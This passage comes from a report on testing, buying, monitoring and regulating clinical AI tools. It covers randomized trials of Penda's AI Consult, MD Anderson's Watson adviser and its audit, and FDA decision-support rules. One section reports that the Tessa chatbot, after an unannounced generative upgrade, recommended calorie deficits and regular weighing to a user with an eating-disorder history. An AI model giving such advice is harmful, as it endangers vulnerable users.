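When patients use a system themselves, the test has to include patients. Bean and colleagues, led by the Oxford Internet Institute, ran a randomized study of the public that compared language models working alone with people using them. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in Nature Medicine. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) reports that the study gave each of 1,298 British adults one of ten medical scenarios, which included a common cold and gallstones. Clive Flashman, the chief digital officer of Patient Safety Learning, calls it the largest user study yet of chatbots giving medical advice to the public, and he uses the lesson he draws from it as his article's title.

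Testing a model both on its own and with users helps to locate a failure. If the model handles a complete written case correctly but a person using it for the same case doesn't reach the right decision, the person may have left out a symptom, the model may have failed to ask about it, or the person may have misunderstood the answer. A model with more medical knowledge would fix none of these problems unless it also asked better questions or explained its answers more clearly. Researchers can read the conversations to see which problem was most common.

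Bean's study is limited because its participants were acting out a scenario. Someone with real gallstones can say exactly where it hurts, but may be too frightened or in too much pain to type a careful description. A company that sells a health chatbot should repeat the comparison using its current model.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model as well as their usual resources had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only the usual resources. That difference could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A hospital that had seen only the model's score might have expected its doctors to improve by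 much more than two points.

A newer simulation had a better result. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 62.3 percent of consultations without the assistant and 74.6 percent with it, after statistical adjustment. They put the right diagnosis first in 47.8 percent of consultations without the assistant and 57.0 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

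The assistant may have helped more because its suggestions appeared during the consultation without the doctor having to ask. Penda's experience is consistent with this, since clinicians used the first version of AI Consult, which required a click, in only about 60 percent of visits. But the Spanish researchers chose difficult cases and didn't let the unassisted doctors look anything up, so the study probably overstates the benefit in an ordinary clinic. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE-assisted care with usual care, which is a more useful comparison for a hospital.

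### Fewer errors, but no clear effect on health

Penda's second version runs automatically and marks each stage of a visit green (no concern), yellow (optional advice) or red (an alert that the clinician must acknowledge). From January to April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 of these visits.

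Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. If the ratings are right, this is a worthwhile improvement, but about half of the visits still included a treatment error.

The ratings have weaknesses. The physicians who rated the visits often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 for treatment. They also judged the notes rather than the patients, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, which can make the same care look better. This effect is most likely in history-taking, where errors fell the most, by 32 percent. Better notes probably don't explain the whole reduction in errors, because the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions.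 OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Coaching seems to have mattered a lot. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent, which could have been chance. Penda then held training sessions, appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to help colleagues, and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The reduction reached 13 percent only after these changes. A hospital that buys similar software without the coaching shouldn't expect the same result.

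The study didn't find a clear benefit for patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those treated with AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of the care they received. They were less likely to do so if the raters thought they had received an inappropriate drug (7.9 percent, compared with 12.3 percent), perhaps because they were satisfied to get it.

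A second trial measured patients' health more directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts judged which patients had a treatment failure, such as death or symptoms that didn't resolve. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinicians didn't.

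Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described the result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the 23 percent comes from an analysis that adjusts for differences between clinics and clinicians. Some adjustment was needed because one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. Still, the adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial didn't establish a decrease.

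The study also didn't show that the tool has no effect. With roughly 100 failures in each group, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 25 or so, so AI Consult would have had to prevent more than a quarter of all failures for its effect to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

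Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI Consult. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in more concrete measures: correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and the care of malnourished children. Some of the patient groups were small, however. The tool may improve health by an amount too small for this trial to detect, or part of the improvement may be in the written records and not in the care itself. Unlike the earlier study, this one added no incentives to use the tool, which may also have reduced the tool's effect.

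Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Finding it may help the boy greatly, but the benefit might well not show up in a two-week count of treatment failures.

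A single hospital can't recruit 139,000 patients, but it can join other hospitals that use the same product, or run its trial among patients who often have bad outcomes, such as older people with several illnesses. It can also measure something closely tied to health, such as whether patients with high blood pressure have it under control six months later. Penda's tool used GPT-4o in both studies. Today's models are much better, so a current product might do more for patients, but its seller would have to show that clinicians act on the better advice.

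### Measuring overreliance

Measuring how much wrong advice misleads clinicians requires a comparison with clinicians who don't see the advice, because they might make the same mistake alone. Cusacovich and colleagues made this comparison by also running their assistant in consultations where doctors couldn't see its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who didn't. Seeing the wrong suggestion therefore appears to have raised the rate of that mistake by 17 percentage points, but there were so few cases that the difference could be due to chance.

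The review of Penda's first version lacked such a comparison. Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians acted at least partly on 67 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations (58 percent), but on only 22 percent of the beneficial ones. This gap may reflect whether the advice required a change rather than how persuasive it was. In many of the major cases, the tool had endorsed or failed to correct a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so a clinician who changed nothing would seem to have followed harmful advice, while following good advice usually required a change.

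Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. In 362 of the 1,469 consultations, they left a risk in place although the tool had given helpful guidance. In the later trial, experts considered 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only 195 of them. A test that measures only overreliance would miss this, and a hospital might respond to the results by teaching its staff to be more suspicious of the tool when they already ignore too much of its good advice.

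Overreliance can also lead a clinician to fail to act because the system gave no warning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an error of omission, as distinct from an error of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice. AI Consult's green marks could cause errors of omission. In about a third of the visits that ended with a green mark for treatment, physicians still found a treatment error. A hospital could test whether the mark makes clinicians less careful by comparing error rates in similar visits where clinicians see it and where they don't.

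Researchers have also checked clinicians' notes for signs of copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. A statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's output. The result is reassuring, but the notes would look much the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had usually agreed with them.

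A direct test needs cases in which the advice is known to be wrong. A hospital can't deliberately give clinicians bad advice about current patients, so it should use past or synthetic cases. For each case, it should randomly choose whether the clinician gets no advice, correct advice, wrong advice or no warning where one is needed. The wrong advice should come from errors the system has made, because absurd answers are too easy to reject. It also shouldn't appear too often, because clinicians who see it in a third of cases may become more alert than they would be at work.

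The results can show whether the system helps on balance. Suppose right advice raises clinicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40 points. If the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, average accuracy rises by about 3 points. If it is wrong in 20 percent, accuracy falls by 4 points. The break-even point is an error rate of about 11 percent. A hospital should do this calculation separately for specialists, generalists and trainees, because a system that helps one group may harm another.

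## Buying in stages, monitoring and stopping

A test protects a hospital only if the hospital can still cancel the purchase after seeing the results. MD Anderson Cancer Center paid outside firms $62.1 million for the Oncology Expert Advisor, its Watson-based treatment adviser, and never used it in patient care. It paid most of that money before anyone outside the hospital had tried the system.

### From one leukemia to lung cancer

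MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. It was worth $2.4 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. At first, the system was meant to advise only on myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of blood cancers.

In October 2013 MD Anderson announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer" (MD Anderson, 2013). It expected the system to help doctors plan and adjust treatment, warn them of adverse events, and give clinicians in its network access to the hospital's expertise from anywhere in the world. It also expected researchers to compare groups of patients and find out why some had responded differently to a drug. At the time, the hospital and IBM had only a prototype to show. A month later, MD Anderson's *The future of cancer treatment and research*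 (2013) told patients that doctors would "soon" use the system. Further down the same page, Courtney DiNardo, a leukemia doctor who was testing it, said nobody yet knew when it would be available to patients.

By then the project was growing. CIO, a trade publication, reports that the hospital added five more types of leukemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later, and extended the IBM contract 12 times. Dinsmore dates the first expansion later in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a critical blog post that quotes university documents. He writes that the team asked the university's governing board for another $14 million to cover the extra leukemias about 18 months into the work. On either date, the hospital added diseases before the first version had helped treat any patients.

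The plan also included pilots at two other hospitals, which never took place. Lynda Chin, who led the project until she left MD Anderson in April 2015, told The Wall Street Journal that the partner hospitals had shown a "lack of engagement or interest". According to Dinsmore, she also told auditors that compliance and security reviews of the online database had taken too long. He considers the two explanations contradictory, because a hospital with no interest never reaches a security review. Both could be true if the slow reviews made the hospitals lose interest. MD Anderson could have asked those hospitals in 2012 whether they wanted the product and what their security staff would require.

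In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its medical record system, ClinicStation, with Epic's. The internal pilots had used ClinicStation, and nobody adapted the adviser to Epic. The adviser's information on drugs and clinical trials also went out of date. IBM stopped supporting the adviser on September 1, 2016. The agreement then in force described the adviser as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited its use in treatment except for testing, according to the audit, as quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*.

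### Where the money went

The University of Texas System, which oversees MD Anderson, released its audit on January 31, 2017. Press accounts of the audit agree on the total and on roughly $39 million for IBM, but differ on how much went to PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the consulting firm MD Anderson hired to write a business plan. Forbes, as quoted in Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*, reported $39.2 million for IBM and $21.2 million for PwC. Ars Technica reported nearly $23 million for PwC. The higher figure may be the total minus IBM's share, in which case it includes about $1.7 million that went to other firms.

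The true cost was more than $62.1 million. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* notes that this figure leaves out staff time, technology infrastructure and administrative support. According to a contract term that Dinsmore quotes, if the system had gone into full use, the hospital would also have owed IBM about a third of the value it produced, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year. Dinsmore estimates that MD Anderson treated about 300 patients with myelodysplastic syndromes a year, so the fee would have been at least $18,000 per patient. That would have made sense only if the system served many more patients than the first plan covered.

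Fierce Biotech reports that the auditors found no competitive bidding for six of seven service agreements, and that fees were "consistently set just below the amount that would have required Board approval". The hospital paid invoices whether or not contractors had provided the agreed services. It also spent donations before they arrived, which left the project $11.59 million in deficit.

### Rival accounts of the failure

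The auditors reviewed contracts and purchasing. They stated that their results were not an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities, which a separate consultant was reviewing. Louisa Roberts, an IBM Watson Health executive, told BioWorld the same thing: "It was not an assessment of the technology." Anyone who cites the audit as proof that the software failed is misusing it.

IBM also misused the state audit. Its official statement claimed that "as reported in the state's finding", Watson had achieved 90 percent accuracy in lung cancer. The auditors had only relayed statements from the hospital's oncology staff, who said that accuracy was "near 90 percent" in internal pilot tests and that the system needed significant updating before further tests. IBM elsewhere described the figure as agreement with experts, which doesn't establish that the advice was correct. An IBM spokesperson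 also called the project a success that "likely could have been deployed" if MD Anderson had wanted. That may be a fair judgment of a research project, but it is hard to reconcile with an agreement under which the system wasn't ready for patients.

Chin also defended the work in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, calling it "a success technically" and saying it could do what her team had designed it to do. Later that year, in the STAT interview that Scientific American reprinted, she said that besides the messy records, her team hadn't settled how to test such an adviser's safety or fit it into doctors' daily work. But the "showstopper" was too little data. She said even 10,000 lung cancer patients is not a very big number. Ten yes-or-no attributes would divide them into groups averaging about ten people, far too few to show which treatment works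 better.

Dinsmore replies that the team knew from the start how many patients it had, so a shortage of data was a reason not to begin. That holds for only one of the project's two tasks, finding new patterns among patients, which needs far more patients than a single hospital has. Suggesting treatments that regulators have already approved doesn't need such numbers, and was hard but feasible. A narrower contract would have separated the two tasks.

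William McRaven, the university's chancellor, partly defended the payments, writing that research goals shift and often make the original contracts moot. Chin said that her team had met and reviewed the deliverables, although they no longer matched what the contract had specified 18 months earlier. But McRaven said the incomplete records made it impossible to tell whether contractors had met the revised milestones. Chin and McRaven may both be right. A hospital can let a research project change direction if somebody writes down the new goal, and how to test it, before the next payment.

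Calling the project research is also hard to reconcile with the hospital's other actions. It had told patients that doctors would soon use the system, and it had hired PwC to plan the business. After the audit, MD Anderson's president, Ronald DePinho, told employees that he had put the project on hold to develop "a more mature commercialization plan". By then the hospital had paid PwC more than $21 million.

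### The team's own results

The project team published its measurements in the journal *The Oncologist* in June 2019. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, by Simon, DiNardo and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM, used past records, with reference answers for about 1,000 patients.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract facts that don't depend on time, such as the diagnosis | F1 score of 90–96% |
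| Extract facts that do, such as the sequence of past treatments | F1 score of 63–65% |
| Suggest approved treatments | 99.9% recall, 88% precision |
| Find clinical trials the patient could join | 97.9% recall, 96.9% precision |

Recall is the share of the right answers that the system found, and precision is the share of its answers that were right. The F1 score is twice their product divided by their sum. If both are 64 percent, so is F1. The system then misses about a third of the dated facts in a record, and about a third of those it reports are wrong.

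By comparison, the treatment results look excellent. The system missed almost no approved options, and a specialist could discard the roughly one in eight suggestions that were wrong. But the right drug for a returning cancer depends on which drugs the patient has already had and in what order, and the system read that history less accurately than any other part of the records. A buyer would need to ask whether the suggestions were based on the system's own reading of the records or on histories that doctors had corrected.

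The results support the team's conclusion that the approach was technically feasible, and they make it hard to call the software worthless. They also confirm that the trouble with records was serious. A test on a few hundred past patients could have measured that trouble before the hospital paid to extend the software to more cancers.

### What to settle before signing

A contract should name a single initial use, such as suggesting the first treatment for adults with newly diagnosed colon cancer at one hospital. Adding another cancer should count as a new purchase, with testing started again from the first test. Otherwise a project can keep expanding without finishing anything that anyone can evaluate.

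Part of each payment should depend on test results, and the hospital or an outside reviewer should run the tests. If the whole fee were conditional, smaller companies might refuse to bid, because a seller has costs even when its product fails. Spending limits should apply to the running total, because each of twelve extensions can look modest to the person approving it.

One named person outside the project should have the power to stop it. Chin conceived, designed and led the Oncology Expert Advisor, and she was married to the hospital's president. Even a scrupulous leader in that position would struggle to recommend closing her own project, and so would her colleagues. Silence also shouldn't count as approval. Chin pointed out that the hospital's technology chiefs had attended weekly meetings without objecting to how she ran the project, while the auditors thought the technology department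 should have been overseeing it. Requiring that department's signature before each stage would have revealed the disagreement.

The budget has to cover connecting the AI system to the hospital's records, maintaining the connection, and rebuilding it when the hospital or the vendor changes its software. Hospitals usually plan a change of record system years ahead, so they know when one is coming. In that case, a hospital can test the AI system on exported files and put off paying for a live connection.

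The hospital and the seller should agree on exit terms while relations are good, because those terms matter most after a falling-out. The hospital should keep its test cases and owe no minimum fee after a failed stage. The seller should return patients' data, delete its own copies, and keep the tested version running long enough for clinicians to stop using it safely.

### A hypothetical contract in three stages

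All figures in this example are invented. A hospital group is buying the colon cancer adviser described above. The last column shows the group's total spending by the time the system fails, including earlier stages.

| Stage | To pass | Fixed fee | Fee on passing | Hospital's own costs | Lost if it fails here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past cases, three months | Outside oncologists reject its advice for 300 random patients at most 5 percentage points more often than the doctors' own choices; no severe errors in 300 separate high-risk cases | $40,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
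| 2. Silent running, then supervised use, at one hospital, six months | It answers for at least 95% of eligible patients; it misreads a fact that changes the treatment for at most 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 | $630,000 |
| 3. Controlled trial at three hospitals, one year | The share of patients who get a treatment that guidelines recommend is at least 5 points higher than without it; serious side effects are at most 1 point more common | $400,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | $1,380,000 |

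A system that passes everything costs $1.58 million. The hospital's own costs rise most at stage 2, which includes $300,000 to connect the system to the hospital's records, a connection that stage 1 doesn't need.

Suppose a system has a 40 percent chance of failing stage 1, a 30 percent chance of failing stage 2 if it gets there, and a 20 percent chance of failing stage 3 if it gets that far. About one system in three passes all three stages. A group that committed the full $1.58 million at the start would lose an average of about $1.05 million per purchase. Buying in stages cuts the average loss to about $277,000, because the weakest systems fail before the group has spent much on them.

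The rule of no severe errors will also reject some good systems. A system that makes such errors in 0.1 percent of high-risk cases has a 26 percent chance of making at least one in a test of 300 cases. The contract could therefore allow one retest on 300 new cases. However, a system with a true rate of 1 percent that isn't improved between tests would then pass about 10 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The contract has to state the number of retests, since a seller with unlimited attempts will pass eventually.

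At MD Anderson, stage 2 would have exposed the problem with Epic. The group in this example wouldn't pay for stage 3 until the other hospitals had signed up. The drawback is that the three stages take 21 months, and in 2026 a seller may replace its language model several times in that time. Each new model should go through the stage 1 cases and any part of stage 2 that the change could affect. Repeating stage 1 takes far less work because the cases already exist.

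### Tessa and the unannounced update

The same rule has to apply after launch. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa, which researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and Stanford had designed to help prevent eating disorders. Its answers came from a human-written script. In a randomized trial of about 700 women at risk, those who used Tessa became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. This was much better evidence than IBM ever had for Watson for Oncology.

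In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, published answers in which Tessa recommended a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories and regular weighing. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline. NPR reported that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI to its question-answering feature in 2022. The head of Cass said the charity's contract covered the change. The charity's chief executive said nobody had told her organization about the change, which it would not have approved.

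If the upgrade produced those answers, as these accounts suggest, the trial had tested a different product from the one Maxwell used. A scripted chatbot can give a bad answer only if someone has written one or the software picks the wrong one, while a generative model can compose new bad answers. A contract should therefore require notice, say 30 days ahead and with a version number, of any change to the model, its instructions, its sources or its safety filters. The hospital can then run the old and new versions on its fixed test cases and have a clinician read every answer that changed.

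### Watching a system that hasn't changed

Performance can also decline while the software stays the same, for example when new drugs appear, a laboratory changes its units, or a clinic starts to see older patients. Engineers call this drift. Survival figures would show the damage only years later, so the hospital has to track measures that change sooner, such as how often the system gives no answer, how often important information is missing, and how often clinicians reject the advice.

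These numbers also vary by chance. If clinicians usually reject 15 percent of 200 recommendations a month, the rate will fall between 10 and 20 percent in most months even if nothing has changed. A jump to 25 percent deserves investigation, because the advice may have got worse or a new group of doctors may disagree with it. A sharp drop also deserves investigation, because clinicians may have stopped checking the recommendations.

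Rejections don't reveal mistakes that nobody notices, so specialists should also review a random sample of answers. If the rate of severe errors has risen to 2 percent, a sample of 50 answers has a 64 percent chance of including at least one. Three such monthly samples together have a 95 percent chance.

Clinicians and patients need a simple way to report problems, including errors that someone caught in time. Each report should record the system's version, the information it received, its full answer and what the clinician did next. A low number of reports isn't evidence of safety, because busy people report few problems. One report can still be enough to act on, as Maxwell's was.

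In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organizations and technology companies, issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in health care. They advised hospitals to keep monitoring AI tools after launch, most closely those that influence clinical decisions, and to report safety events confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them. In January 2026 the patient safety organization ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the year's top health technology hazard and recommended regular audits of how AI tools perform. This advice is general, so each hospital has to choose its own numerical standards.

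### When to withdraw it

The hospital should set the conditions for withdrawal before launch, when nobody yet has a reputation to protect. For the hypothetical colon cancer adviser, they might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A severe error in live use, even if a clinician caught it | Turn off advice for that type of patient the same day, then test similar cases |
| A new version without notice | Return to the tested version, or turn the system off until the new one passes |
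| Clinicians reject more than 23% of recommendations in a month | Have specialists review a sample within a week |
| Two or more severe errors in three monthly samples of 50 | Withdraw the system |

Under the last rule, a system whose true rate of severe errors is 2 percent has about an 80 percent chance of being withdrawn in any three-month period. For a system with a true rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 percent. A hospital that cannot tolerate a 2 percent rate for even three months needs larger samples.

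Turning a system off can also hurt patients if clinicians have come to depend on it. The charity behind Tessa had already decided to close its staffed helpline, and the two services ended within days of each other. A hospital should know who will do the work when the software stops and should rehearse the handover, particularly where no specialist is available to take over.

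## Who is responsible for checking the claims

No US regulator required IBM to show that Watson for Oncology helped patients before selling it. Many people assume a regulator has already done the kind of checking that a hospital does when it tests a system in stages. Two kinds of law can apply to such a product. Medical device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demand evidence before a sale. Consumer-protection law lets officials act against misleading claims, but usually only after customers have relied on them.

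### How IBM could sell Watson without a trial

When IBM began selling Watson for Oncology in 2014, the FDA had issued no guidance on clinical decision support software. According to *What's The Deal With Watson?* (2017), an article by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the agency treated some of this software as regulated devices, chose not to enforce the rules for some, and did not consider the rest to be devices.

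Bloomberg News' *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (2015) reports that IBM wanted Congress to decide that Watson wasn't a device like a pacemaker and shouldn't need lengthy clinical trials. Eric Topol, a genomics professor who used Watson in his research, agreed that it didn't need to be regulated like a device, because doctors make the final diagnosis. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, thought such products should go through clinical trials.

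The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, exempted some decision support software from device regulation. IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying between 2013 and June 2017, though it said only a fraction concerned health software, according to Fierce Healthcare (2017). The exemption was narrower than IBM had hoped, because it applies only if a health professional can review the basis for the advice. Arnold & Porter's lawyers still thought Watson would probably qualify in many of its uses, partly because IBM itself described it as a tool that doctors wouldn't primarily rely on.

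The Act can't explain the first two years of sales, which came before it. Device regulation would not necessarily have required a clinical trial either. Makers of many moderate-risk devices get them onto the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without a trial. But regulation would have given the FDA a chance to examine IBM's evidence and required IBM to report serious injuries.

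### The four tests

Software must pass all four of the Act's tests to be exempt. The table applies the tests as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets them.

| To be exempt, software must | Watson for Oncology | A health chatbot for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Probably passes, since it used facts such as the tumor's features | Fails if, for example, it interprets a continuous glucose monitor's readings |
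| Work from medical information, such as records, guidelines and studies | Probably passes, though its training cases were unpublished | Depends on its sources |
| Support a health professional's decision without directing it | Passes, since it gave doctors a ranked list | Fails, since the user isn't a professional |
| Let the professional independently review the basis for its advice | Doubtful | Fails for the same reason |

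The first test would probably have separated two of IBM's cancer products. The FDA treats software as a device if it reads a file of a patient's genetic variants and recommends drugs, which is close to what Watson for Genomics did. Software can stay exempt if a doctor enters the result of an authorized gene test, but not if it interprets the raw genetic data itself.

Watson for Oncology is weakest on the fourth test. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and the basis for the ranking. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings on each drug's label. Watson supplied articles too, but its advice came from how the New York doctors had trained it, so a doctor could read every article and still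 not know the basis for the advice. Taewoo Kang had this problem with the taxane recommendation.

Another of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the fourth test. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but doctors can't find out how those cases divide among hospitals and types of patient, or which facts most influenced the advice. The 2017 version of Watson for Oncology would probably have failed by these standards too. However, IBM stopped selling it years before the FDA wrote this guidance. The guidance is also nonbinding, so a company may satisfy the law in another way.

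The fourth test is hard to enforce because it also depends on what the company *intends*. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) argues that a company's own statements usually determine its intent, even if it knows that some doctors rely mainly on the software. Pilar Ossorio is the bioethicist who had wanted proof before Watson reached patients. On this reading, IBM wouldn't have lost its exemption just because an American hospital followed Watson as closely as the Mongolian one did. The FDA could still overrule a company by showing that its software is too opaque for any doctor to review, which would make the company's stated intent implausible.

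Software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The FDA regards software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, although it doesn't enforce the rules for some of these products. OpenAI's statement that its health feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" warns users, and it can also affect whether the feature legally counts as a device.

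Such a disclaimer isn't conclusive, because the FDA can also consider the company's advertising and what its representatives say. It would be hard to argue that a chatbot is a medical device because it explains what a cholesterol test measures. The argument is much stronger if the chatbot tells someone with chest pain whether to go to the hospital, and stronger still if the company advertises that ability.

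### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published its current guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. The FDA's website still listed it as final in September. The guidance replaced a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the present chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it had added conditions without a clear basis in the law.

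Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options still fails the third test. But the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other three tests. One of its examples is software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results to suggest possible diagnoses to a professional, or a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. A language-model product for doctors could fit that description.

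*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that urgency now counts only under the fourth test. A doctor who has to act at once can't review the software's reasoning. The new policy can therefore cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours.

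The single-answer policy has a weakness because the company usually has to decide for itself, before selling the product, whether only one option is appropriate. Cancer specialists often disagree about that, and a system that gives a wrong answer with high confidence will also present only one. The fourth test could limit the damage. The FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation, and that the output identify missing information. A language model's maker can publish all of this and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

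The FDA's commissioner said the changes were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Gonzalez and Newberger (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). They note the agency didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes this large. The next day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). The reissued decision-support guidance still refers readers to an international version of that document.

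### An advertised error rate in Texas

Companies that sell software exempt from device law still have to comply with laws against deceptive advertising. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the national law, which requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. States have their own laws, and officials can use them to challenge a number in an advertisement without first deciding whether the product is a device.

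In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an agreement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up.) Paxton's office alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

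Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. In a reply quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said the rate depended on its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity, because the industry had no common one. It also objected that the agreement didn't mention safety and that there was no evidence of a risk to the public. Pieces paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on them. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general's office can end it after one if the company asks.

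Neither side's statements give the number of summaries checked, so an outsider can't tell who was right about the rate. To support a claim of at most one severe error per 100,000 outputs with 95 percent confidence, the company would need to check about 300,000 independent outputs and find no severe errors. This follows from the rule of three, which requires 3/*n* to be no more than 1/100,000. If reviewers found one severe error, the company would need to check about 474,000 outputs in total.

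If a clinician takes five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 people working full time for a year. Software could do a first check, but if it caught only half of the severe errors, finding none in 300,000 summaries would support an upper limit no lower than 2 severe errors per 100,000 summaries.

The rate also depends on what the company counts. If a summary contains 20 statements, a rate of 1 per 100,000 statements means about one severe error in every 5,000 summaries. A hospital that produces 500 summaries a day would have one about every ten days. At 1 per 100,000 summaries, it would have one about every 200 days. The rate also depends on how the company defines "severe". If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, one company might count the omission itself as a severe error, while another might count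 it only if a doctor prescribes penicillin. A buyer needs the definition, the unit, the number of outputs checked and the names of those who checked them.

Consumer-protection law works best against specific claims like this one and would be much harder to use against vague praise such as "a trusted, qualified resource". Enforcement could therefore encourage companies to make vaguer claims, unless buyers refuse to accept them.

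### The European rules

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a device and needs an independent body's approval, even if a doctor can review its reasoning. In 2017, Arnold & Porter expected the new rules to cover some software that had previously escaped regulation. Companies must provide clinical evidence, though not always from a new trial. As in the United States, the maker's stated purpose matters, so a disclaimer can affect a chatbot's regulatory status.

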